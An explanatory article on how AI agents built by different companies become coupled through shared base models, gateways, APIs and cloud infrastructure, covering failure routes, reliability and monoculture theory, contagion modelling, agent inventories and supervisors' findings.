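# Hidden Coupling Among AI Agents Through Shared Models, APIs and Infrastructure

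## What AI agents share and how one fault reaches many

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Businesses use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Most of these businesses rent a model from one company, tools from several others and computers from yet another, and competing agents often depend on the same few suppliers. When a shared part fails, agents that seem unrelated can fail with it. Hidden coupling is a link through which one fault can affect several agents, and which the companies that developed them cannot see from their own records.

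### One request, from the chat window to the data centre

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, the model receives the result, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. The study's consultations with companies in mid-2026 found few ambitious public-facing agents. The typical agent followed a handbook of standard procedures, answered from retrieved documents, and declined to answer when it found no source.

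Suppose a furniture retailer has built an agent like that. A customer asks where their sofa is and whether it can come on Friday instead. The agent software adds the retailer's instructions and the conversation so far, and sends it all as one message to a gateway, software that passes an agent's requests to one or more model providers. The gateway picks a provider and calls its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its service. The API passes the message to the base model, a large trained model on which many products are built. The model responds with a request to look up the order. The agent software sends that request to a tool server, a program that connects the agent to an outside system, in this case the retailer's order database. The answer goes back to the model, which produces a second request, for the courier's booking system. A third call to the model produces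 the reply the customer reads.

So answering one question took three model calls and two tool calls, several of which crossed company boundaries. Most of the programs involved run in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area whose machines a cloud company rents out. Traffic to the model API passes through a content-delivery network, a set of servers in many places that relay and filter web traffic. The lowest layer is the data centre itself, with its chips, power supply and cooling.

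| Layer | Who owns it in the example | What the retailer can see | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The retailer | Code, instructions, conversation logs | Nobody |
| Gateway | A software company | Its own requests, and which provider answered | The gateway company, across all its customers |
| Tool servers | The retailer (orders) and the courier (deliveries) | Its own server in full; only replies and errors from the courier's | The courier, for its own server |
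| Model API | The model provider | Replies, delays, error codes, a public status page | The provider, across all its customers |
| Base model | The model provider | A name and a version label | The provider |
| Cloud region | A cloud company | The region it rents itself, seldom the ones its suppliers rent | The cloud company |
| Content-delivery network | A network company | Usually nothing until it fails | The network company |
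| Data centre | The cloud company or its landlord | Nothing | The operator |

The customer will blame the retailer, which can see all of one row and only half of another. Neumann and Singh (2026) reach the same conclusion about a customer-service chatbot in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. Each party generally sees only what it manages, and typically no one sees the whole. They argue that using a model with openly published weights does not solve this, because the software and infrastructure around it can stay closed. Agents add to the difficulty because they may choose their tools while running, so the suppliers involved can differ from one request to the next.

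Many companies buy a finished agent through products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Amazon Bedrock Agents instead of building one, which puts one more firm between them and the layers below. There are fewer suppliers to choose from in the lower layers. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), nearly all AI deployments depend on companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud for computing, storage and networking, and developers who buy AI services often have little view of what happens upstream.

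"Above" here means towards the source. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call a company upstream if it provides inputs that another company needs for its AI work, and downstream if it receives them. They prefer the term "network" because the same firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. The retailer is a downstream developer because it builds an agent on parts that providers supply.

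### Coupling, concentration and correlation

An insurer might have a claims agent built by different engineers from the retailer's, on a different gateway and a different provider's model. The two companies' supplier lists would have no name in common. But if both model providers rent machines in the same data centre, a power fault there would stop both agents. Neither company can see this coupling. The data-centre operator can see only part of it, because it knows its two tenants but not which agents depend on them. A developer can also know about a dependence without knowing which agents share it. The retailer knows the name of its base model but cannot find out which other companies' agents run on it.

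Market concentration, by contrast, means that a few suppliers hold most of a market, and it can be measured from sales figures alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, puts three cloud companies at roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on, and three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) at 80% of their market. Shares that large make common dependence likely, but they don't show which agents would stop together. The retailer and the insurer may have chosen different providers even if the market has only three. Twenty small gateway companies may also all rent from one cloud region, which their market shares would not reveal.

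Error correlation is the degree to which models fail on the same cases beyond what chance would produce. It is a statistical pattern that can arise without a common supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from infrastructure concentration because agents from different firms, trained on overlapping data, may settle on similar strategies without anyone coordinating them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than two weak models from the same company.

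Agents can also be coupled without showing correlated errors. Two agents can depend on one data centre for years without failing together, because the data centre has not failed yet. Counting suppliers and testing answers therefore measure different things, and neither replaces knowing which parts particular agents share.

### Four routes from one fault to many agents

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail because a part they share has failed. Suppose the model provider changes a filter, and the new version rejects any message that contains a street address. The retailer's agent can no longer arrange deliveries, a pharmacy's agent cannot send out prescriptions, and a taxi firm's agent cannot take bookings, even though none of these agents has affected the others. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification can repeat identically in every copy that runs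 from it, which has no equivalent in a workforce of employees who think independently.

In a cascade, a failure passes from a supplier to those who rely on it, and then to those who rely on them. Suppose a cloud region loses the database where the gateway company keeps its customers' passwords. The gateway company can no longer log its customers in, so the retailer's agent stops, although its model is running normally and the retailer has never had an account with that cloud company. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an update to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which could pass down to countless products when the companies involved communicate badly or not at all.

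Neumann and Singh use "cascade" more broadly, for the way components alter each other's effects, and nothing breaks down in their main example. In it, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the chain ends in a formal report. Unlike an outage, an error like this can pass through several companies' systems while every status page shows normal operation.

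Contagion is the spread of harmful content or behaviour from one agent to another through what they read and write. For example, a supplier's agent wrongly lists a sofa as under safety recall in a shared product catalogue. The retailer's agent reads the entry and cancels an order, citing the recall. The courier's agent reads the cancellation and marks the whole product line as unsafe to carry. The agents don't need to share a model or a cloud region, as long as one reads what another writes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates contagion from common exposure with two questions about a population of agents: whether their failures are correlated, and whether a compromise in one spreads to the rest.

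The fourth route is load transfer, in which users or programs leave a failed service and overload the one they switch to. Suppose the retailer's model provider goes down, and thousands of gateways switch their traffic to a second provider within a minute. The second provider has no fault of its own, but its machines cannot keep up, and the insurer's agent, which has always used that provider, begins to time out. The insurer never depended on the provider that failed. Other companies' backup plans, though sensible, connected it to the failure, and the insurer has no record of those plans.

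A single incident can spread by more than one of these routes. The power fault in the shared data centre is a common cause of failure at the two model providers that rent machines there. The failure then cascades from each provider to its customers, and it may also start a load transfer to a third provider. The routes still need separate names because their remedies differ. Having a second model provider helps against the faulty filter but not against the false recall notice, and it may cause the overload at the insurer's provider.

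### Why a developer's own records do not reveal the link

The retailer's logs contain every failed conversation, but they cannot expose a coupling because individual failure rates do not determine how often systems fail together. If the retailer's agent and the insurer's agent are each down for 20 hours out of 1,000, the outages may fall in the same 20 hours or in 40 different ones, and each company's log would be identical in both cases. Even ten years of the retailer's records would give an excellent estimate of its own failure rate but no information about the insurer.

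In a laboratory trial for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 automated missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent works on whatever the first has passed to it. But the shared model also contributed, because the association dropped significantly when the researchers gave the second agent a different model. They could measure this only because they ran both agents and scored them on the same missions, which two competing companies do not do.

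If the retailer and the insurer pooled their logs, they would learn that their failures coincide, but not why. To the retailer, a timeout looks much the same whether the gateway, the API or the data centre caused it. Providers' statements may not identify the cause either. After ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffered overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) noted that public information had not confirmed a common cause. Public documents also do not fully show who depends on whom. Cen and colleagues, who set out to map the links between AI companies from such documents, acknowledge that the documents leave out private deals.

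### The concern as researchers stated it before the evidence came in

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the fullest early account. It lists "network effects" among seven conditions that can lead groups of agents to fail. A network's behaviour depends on how its nodes, such as agents or companies, are connected, as well as on the quality of each node. The survey cites the example of an electricity grid, where the power lines most likely to bring down the grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded.

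Hammond and colleagues argue that there are few leading models because only well-resourced companies can afford to train them, and that if the trend continues, many agents will run on a small number of similar models. These models become critical nodes, with far more connections than the rest of the network, and the agents built on them inherit the same failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Overlap in training data could make even models from different companies more alike. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a developer's update could inadvertently connect or disconnect a vast number of downstream agents. They concede in a footnote that newer developers such as DeepSeek had begun to produce leading models more cheaply, which weakens the premise that the number of such models must stay small.

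*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* separately discusses errors that pass from one system to the next, and illustrates them with a small experiment. GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite it was tested on how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the figure should not be applied to present models, but the experiment does illustrate the report's central point that a system can work as intended locally and contribute to serious harm globally. The report recommends monitoring whole networks of agents, releasing model updates gradually, and using more varied models. Its case about correlated failure among deployed agents was a forecast, however, and it described groups of advanced agents as still rare in early 2025.

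In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same assessment as a year earlier in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which was guided by over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They judged that agents built on the same base model, or using the same tools, may show correlated failures, and that the risk may grow as multi-agent systems become more common. They wrote that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", and that it was unclear how much of the older research on conventional software and earlier kinds of AI applied to agents based on language models.

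That judgement could mean either that joint failures were rare or that they happened but left only scattered entries in the logs of companies that never compared them. The outages, security incidents and experiments recorded since then can help show which is true.

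## What the theory of shared components predicts

Two unconnected services will sometimes fail together by chance, so a joint failure is not enough to show that they share a component. The number of joint failures has to be compared with the number expected by chance. Reliability engineers worked this out for power stations and aircraft, where a backup is of little use if it fails along with the main system.

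### Two providers in one data centre

A retailer's agent can call either of two model providers, each of which is down 1% of the time. If nothing connects the providers, both are down for 1% of 1% of the time, which is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year. Suppose instead that a tenth of each provider's failures come from a data centre they share. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The data centre fails 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time, and stops both providers.
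2. Each provider fails for reasons of its own the other 0.9% of the time. Both do so at once, by coincidence, 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time.
3. The sum is about 0.108%, or nine and a half hours a year.

Joint failure is now almost eleven times as frequent, although nine-tenths of each provider's failures are independent of the other's. The data centre accounts for 93% of the joint downtime, so improving anything else barely reduces it. If both providers halved their own failures, joint downtime would fall only to 0.102%. Adding a third provider in the same data centre instead would reduce it to 0.1001%, whereas three independent providers would all be down at once only 0.0001% of the time.

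Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor. The value of one tenth used here is invented, and a real value has to come from records that cover both providers together. Even a beta factor of one in a hundred would roughly double the joint failures compared with full independence. The calculation also assumes that a fault in the shared part stops both providers and that all other failures are independent. A provider with spare machines elsewhere might keep running, which would make 0.108% too high. The figure is too low if customers of the failed provider overload the other one.

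### A hundred agents worth five

Outages are all or nothing, but agents also make errors of different sizes, and these can cancel out. For example, a sofa factory might supply a hundred shops, each with an agent whose forecast of next month's sales is typically wrong by 10 sofas. If the errors are independent, some shops order too many sofas and others too few, and the factory's total is typically wrong by only 100.

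Let σ² be the variance of each agent's error (its average squared distance from the mean, so that σ is the typical size), and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the average of N errors is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² each, and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ² each:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

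The part with N in the denominator shrinks as agents join. The part ρσ² stays where it is.

| Number of agents | Variance if independent (σ² = 1) | Variance if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2008 |

With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred agents cancel their errors only as well as 4.8 independent agents would, and adding more agents can never do better than five independent ones. The factory's total is typically wrong by 456 sofas, instead of the 100 expected if the errors were independent. Dividing the shops evenly among four base models whose errors were unrelated to each other's would reduce the variance from 0.208 to 0.058.

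The formula assumes that every pair of agents has the same correlation and that it doesn't change over time. Agents on one model might show almost no correlation for eleven months and then all go wrong on the day of a bad update, and an average over the year would hide this. The formula also leaves out any error that all the agents make every month, because variance measures only departures from the mean. The gain from using four models depends on their errors being unrelated.

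### Programs that fail together without sharing a part

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. To protect aircraft and reactors from programming mistakes, they had separate teams write the same program and took a majority vote on the results. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the mistakes would still overlap even if the teams never communicated.

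The model covers all the programmers who might be hired for the job. For each input, let θ be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of joint failure is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. If the programs failed independently, the probability would be only the square of the average, so the variance is the excess. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

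Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The effect can be much larger. Suppose no program fails on 98% of a task's inputs, but half of all programs fail on each of the remaining 2%. Each program then fails 1% of the time on average, like the providers above, but two of them fail together 0.5% of the time. That is fifty times the rate under independence and almost five times the rate for the providers with a common data centre, even though these programs share no components.

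In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a vote among five programs cuts failures by a factor of about a hundred. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than a hundred thousand. Eckhardt and Lee also found cases in which adding programs makes the vote worse, because there are some inputs that more than half of all programmers would handle incorrectly. They had no data on how the difficulty of inputs varies in practice, so they chose the distributions themselves.

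The best-known test came a year later, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that joint failures were far too common for the programs to be failing independently. Even so, groups of three programs that voted on the output were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups did worse than some single programs.

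*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. The excess of joint failures over the independent rate is then the covariance between the two difficulties instead of the variance of one. If different inputs are hard for each method, joint failure becomes rarer and can even fall below the independent rate. For someone choosing a backup model, it therefore matters more that the model tends to fail on different cases than that it comes from a different company.

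Both results concern averages over the programs that might have been written, and Littlewood and colleagues accept that the distribution of those programs would never be known. Language models also differ from the teams in these studies because different models may learn from much of the same data.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked how far a developer can keep several models trained on one dataset from failing together. Retraining may fix a mistake caused by randomness in training, but not one caused by a gap in the data, because every run has the same gap. Suppose one loan applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with an unusual but sound credit history. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case every model may reject its members. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records.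 Their proof concerns simple yes-or-no classification in a worst case, so these figures don't carry over to language models, but retraining can't supply missing information in either setting.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or component. The usual objection, borrowed from farming, is that a single shock can harm them all, as a disease can when every plant in a crop is susceptible to it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

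In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own evaluators rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor that gives every customer the same one. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

An invented example shows the effect. Three candidates would be worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing to whichever firm hired them. Each firm's own evaluators produce the correct ranking half the time and a random one otherwise. The vendor's algorithm is slightly better, producing the correct ranking 53% of the time. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

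| | The other firm uses its own evaluators | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluators | £12,708 | £12,621 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | £12,946 | £12,650 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then averages £12,650, but would have averaged £12,708 if neither had bought it. The loss comes from the second hire. With separate evaluators, the firm hiring second judges the remaining candidates independently and sometimes finds a good one the other firm missed. If the firms share a list, it simply takes the next name, so any mistake the list made about the best candidate goes uncorrected.

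Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that both firms prefer to use even though they would be better off if neither did. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is still worth more on average than the second. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. In the proof, they raise the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluators. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each earns only what a firm using its own evaluators would earn against a rival with the more accurate algorithm, which is less than it would earn if both used their own evaluators. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, both firms strictly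 prefer it but are still worse off than if neither used it.

The harm in the example is less than half a percent, and it occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy falls within a narrow range. If the algorithm were correct 60% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. The argument also assumes that firms compete for something only one of them can have. It could apply to agents that hire or buy scarce stock, but not to agents that answer customers' questions, because one agent's good answer doesn't prevent another agent from giving one.

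### When contagion dies out

None of these results involves one agent affecting another. The central quantity in contagion is the reproduction number, which epidemiologists define as the average number of new cases that one case causes. For agents, it is the number of other agents that read an affected agent's output, multiplied by the chance that each one acts on it and passes it on.

If 20 agents read an affected agent's output and each has a 4% chance of becoming affected, the reproduction number is 0.8. One affected agent leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and the expected total is five agents, including the first. At 6% the reproduction number is 1.2, and each round is on average 20% larger than the one before until unaffected agents start to run out. The threshold is one, and just below it small changes have a large effect on the expected total, which is ten agents at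 0.9 and twenty at 0.95.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model outbreaks in a "fleet", a population of agents that may share a model or affect each other. They are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, writing in a personal capacity. An outbreak that takes hold reaches 31% of a large fleet if its reproduction number is 1.2, and 80% if it is 2. Dividing the fleet into 16 groups that cannot affect each other would limit the second outbreak to 5% of the fleet if it starts in only one group, but an attacker who starts it in all 16 would still reach 80%.

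Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish two routes by which a compromise can spread, technical links such as shared passwords, and persuasion, in which an affected agent asks another to do something. If technical links have a reproduction number of 0.8 and persuasion has 0.4, neither would sustain an outbreak alone. Together they make 1.2, which is enough to sustain one, provided that an agent affected by either route can pass the problem on by both. If a persuaded agent can pass on only the persuasion, the overall reproduction number is the larger of the two, 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. They acknowledge that it is an open question which case applies.

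The calculation assumes that agents are linked at random and are much alike. Real agents may read from a few shared catalogues or message boards, where a single entry can reach far more of them than would be expected from an average. The calculation also leaves out repair, which lowers the reproduction number because an agent fixed within an hour has less time to affect others.

### What a shared model does to the worst months

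The variance formula describes typical errors, but bank supervisors care more about rare large losses. Nagaraj and Lee therefore measure a fleet's risk by its average loss in the worst 5% of periods. In one example, each agent causes 0.15 units of ordinary harm on average, and there is a 3% chance of a fault in the shared model that adds one unit for every agent. The average loss per agent over all periods is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. In a very large fleet, ordinary harm evens out to 0.15 per agent, so the worst 5% of periods are those with the shared fault (3%) plus some ordinary ones (2%). The average loss in those periods is 0.15 + 3/5 = 0.75. Adding agents can't reduce it below 0.75, but without the shared fault it would fall towards 0.15.

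The theorem holds everyday harm fixed and leaves out any improvement in quality that sharing might pay for. If a larger budget made the shared fault ten times rarer, the same formula would give 0.21. The size of the floor therefore depends as much on the shared model's reliability as on sharing itself.

One theorem in the monograph covers agents that run on entirely different models but partly copy each other, and copy more when conditions are bad. In the example, agents copy 10% of their peers' average behaviour in calm periods and 60% under stress. Under stress, average harm rises from 0.167 to 0.375 across the whole fleet at once, although the agents share no model, tool or data centre. Using different models does not reduce this effect. Dividing the agents into groups that face separate conditions helps, but slowly, and a market panic may reach all the groups anyway.

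The claim that agents defer more under stress is a conjecture. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment in which language models copied others less than finance professionals had, but the experiment did not test stressful conditions.

The monograph concludes that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that only limiting shared dependence or taking dangerous powers away from agents can. For irreversible actions, this follows almost directly from the model's assumption that checks act only after the harm is done. A check that held a payment for an hour before it went through would count as prevention.

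The argument about incentives requires fewer assumptions. If attackers gain more from a flaw that works on more agents, and finding it takes no more effort, a widely used model is a more attractive target. Each company also pays the full cost of its own precautions, while part of the benefit goes to others, so companies will spend too little on them. All the monograph's figures are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call estimating them from real deployments the central unsolved problem.

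### The case for sharing

Raghavan, who proved the hiring theorem with Kleinberg, has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It starts with the fear that anyone rejected by a shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms employers use. If the first employer turns down the runner-up, the next may hire them. This argument works for jobs but not for decisions without a fixed number of places. If every bank's agent blocks a payment because a shared fraud filter flags the customer's address, no other customer's payment goes through in its place.

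They reply to the hiring theorem that firms can look for information their rivals lack. They cite a generalisation of the theorem in which firms choose freely among shared and independent rankings and always achieve at least half the best possible total. Losing half would still be a large loss, though they expect the gap to be much smaller outside unusual cases. They also object that critics compare a monoculture with decision-makers who err independently. People share prejudices and algorithms share training data, so the realistic alternative to a monoculture is a set of partly correlated judgements. The variance formula supports this objection, since a correlation of 0.2 is enough to remove most of the benefit of having a hundred judgements.

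A shared algorithm can also preserve variety by combining different estimates. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, Hedden and Raghavan compared separate estimates by each firm, one ordinary shared estimate, and a shared estimate that averaged those of all the firms. The averaged estimate picked the best candidates, separate estimates came close behind, and the ordinary shared estimate did worst. They concede that collecting every firm's judgement may be impractical. Pooling also doesn't protect against outages, because if one service combines ten models, every firm that relies on it is still affected when that service fails.

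The objection they find most persuasive is that a monoculture may explore too little. If a shared ranking rates a good supplier poorly early on, no one buys from that supplier, and nobody discovers the mistake. They prove that separate algorithms identify the better of two options more often than a shared one in the long run, if every user takes whatever looks best at the time. They add that most large platforms experiment deliberately, which reduces the problem.

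Sharing is also cheaper, because separate versions multiply the cost of programming. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was an important protection against errors in the requirements. Airbus did use separately written software on the A320. For AI agents, one provider with a large security budget may find flaws that fifty small ones would miss. A single repair can reach every customer at once, though a faulty update can spread just as quickly. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that bias is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

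### Measurements that would decide between them

If a hundred companies each had a service that was down 1% of the time, they could pool their budgets to build a shared service that was down only 0.1% of the time. Each company's downtime would fall from 88 hours a year to 9, but all hundred would be down during the same 9 hours. Sharing removes nine-tenths of the harm if harm is proportional to the number of companies down at once, but makes it about five times worse if harm grows with the square of that number. Both sides could accept every theorem above and still disagree about sharing, because they expect harm to grow differently.

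For furniture retailers, the total harm may be roughly proportional to the number of companies affected, since a customer who waits a day for an answer loses little, however many other shops are affected. The harm grows faster than that for hospitals or payment companies if patients and customers have nowhere else to go. Records of past outages could show whether the harm per company rises with the number affected.

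A company also gains less by switching models the more often the alternatives make the same mistakes, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do. Researchers also need to measure how much sharing improves quality, and how long a repair takes to reach every user compared with a fault. Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments, in which a group of decision-makers moves onto or away from a shared algorithm for outside reasons. If a provider withdrew a model, for example, researchers could compare joint failures before and after the withdrawal, both among companies that had to switch and among similar companies that had never used the model. They would first need to know which companies' agents ran on it.

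## Inventories and surveys of what agents depend on

*Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues at Stanford University, was one of the first public maps of dependencies in AI. It shows datasets, models and applications as points, with lines joining those that depend on each other. For instance, a reader could trace a line from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The map predates most of today's agents and relies on dependencies that companies have made public.

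### Thirty agents and three families of model

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, February 2025) was the first database of agents in use. It listed the parts of each agent, including its base model. The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer agents in more depth, recording 45 facts about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

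To find candidate agents, Staufer and colleagues had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini search the web, then compared the results with three existing lists and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. To be included, an agent had to be publicly available, work with little supervision, handle general tasks and show some sign of importance, such as having a developer worth at least a billion dollars. Seven researchers filled in the entries from documentation, websites and demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. The team gave developers four weeks to correct mistakes but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

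Nearly all the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese developers, who run their own models. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, supports only OpenAI's models and chooses among them automatically.

This is good evidence that the agents rely on few suppliers, but it overstates how often different companies share one, because some of the 30 agents are the model companies' own products, such as ChatGPT Agent, which runs on GPT, and Claude Code, which runs on Claude. A family name also covers many versions, which different clouds may host, so two agents that both run on Claude may not fail together. For nine of the agents, customers can choose between providers, and the index cannot show which one each customer chose.

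Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Sharing a standard creates a weaker link than sharing a tool server, because two agents can use the protocol without calling the same server. A flaw in widely copied software for the protocol could still affect both.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. The share is much higher for safety, where 135 of 240 entries are empty. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclose no results from internal safety tests. An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public, so the developer may have run no test or kept it private.

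The index leaves out agents that do a single job, agents companies use only internally, and anything that takes programming to set up. Neither the furniture retailer's agent nor the insurer's would qualify, although a platform used to build such an agent might. Most businesses' agents are probably more like those two than like ChatGPT Agent, and no public list covers them.

### What a market share counts

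*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. A deployment is presumably any system in use, however many users it has. The study also reports that three cloud companies hold roughly 60% of the cloud market. Analysts usually calculate cloud shares from revenue, so this second figure is best read as a share of spending.

A provider's shares of customers, spending and requests can differ widely, so it matters which one a survey reports. Suppose nine furniture shops each spend £1,000 a month on one provider's model, and a bank spends £91,000 on another's. The shops' provider has 90% of the customers but 9% of the spending. If it failed, nine of the ten companies would lose their agents. If the bank's provider failed, only the bank would lose its agents, but most of the traffic might move to the shops' provider and overload it. Customer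 numbers are therefore better for estimating how many companies a failure would hit directly, and request numbers for estimating how much load would move to other providers.

### What financial supervisors have found

Financial authorities can question companies directly instead of relying on published documents. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their third survey of AI in British finance in November 2024. According to the summary in *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), about three-quarters of firms already used AI and another tenth planned to within three years. Base models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but few were fully autonomous.

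Those percentages measure adoption, so they don't show whether two banks that report using a base model use the same one. The figures are also two years old, so a sixth is probably too low now.

In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, identified concentration among outside suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. According to Shelby, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reached similar conclusions. When the Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of AI in retail finance in January 2026, it also raised the industry's dependence on a few AI infrastructure companies.

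The committee was concerned about correlated trading as well as outages. The blogger elmerdata, in *Algorithmic Monoculture*, quotes its warning that AI-based traders might take "increasingly correlated positions" if many of them use a few vendors' models or the same data. This warning is about what could happen and does not establish that particular firms' positions have moved together. elmerdata also cites a June 2026 report in which the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, called for supervisors to get a better view of correlated exposures that models create.

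### One hiring model at several employers

Recruitment offers more direct evidence, because researchers obtained records from one vendor, pymetrics. It sells assessments in which job applicants play games and a model recommends whom to reject. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, elmerdata reports.

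Bommasani and colleagues compared how often applicants were rejected from every job they applied for with how often this would happen if employers decided independently. With independent decisions, someone who applied for 10 positions could have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected from all of them. With the pymetrics models, it would take 25 applications to bring the chance that low. Among people who applied for 10 positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all 10, at least forty times the rate expected from independent decisions.

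The researchers found 42 models that each screened applicants for more than one company. A rejection by one of those companies meant a rejection by any other that used the same model, which explains part of the excess. The rest may have other causes, such as similarities between one vendor's models even when they are not identical, or some people doing badly at the games.

To test whether some applicants were unsuitable for everything, the researchers scored 939 of them with all 495 applicable models. None failed every model. But with 495 models for different positions, even a weak applicant would have a good chance of passing one, so the result doesn't establish elmerdata's conclusion that people whom every employer rejects "are not failing a test of quality".

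Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. The pattern of rejections was very close to what independent decisions would produce. The contrast suggests that a common vendor makes a difference. However, applications written by researchers probably vary less in quality than real ones, which would make rejections look more independent.

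The audit of pymetrics models is unusual because it links a list of who shares a model to outcomes for the people assessed with it. However, these models are not agents, and the findings may not carry over to software that reads CVs.

### Claude in a rival's data centres

On 6 May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic, which makes Claude. SpaceX is the parent of xAI, which makes the competing chatbot Grok. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the computing capacity of the site, Colossus 1, within the month. This capacity included more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips on which most large AI models run. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) gave the same number of chips. Neither announcement stated the price or length of the lease.

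Both companies said the chips would serve Claude subscribers. Anthropic also raised its API usage limits, crediting the lease and other recent deals. Businesses' agents reach Claude through that API, so they may depend on Colossus too, either directly or because it freed machines elsewhere.

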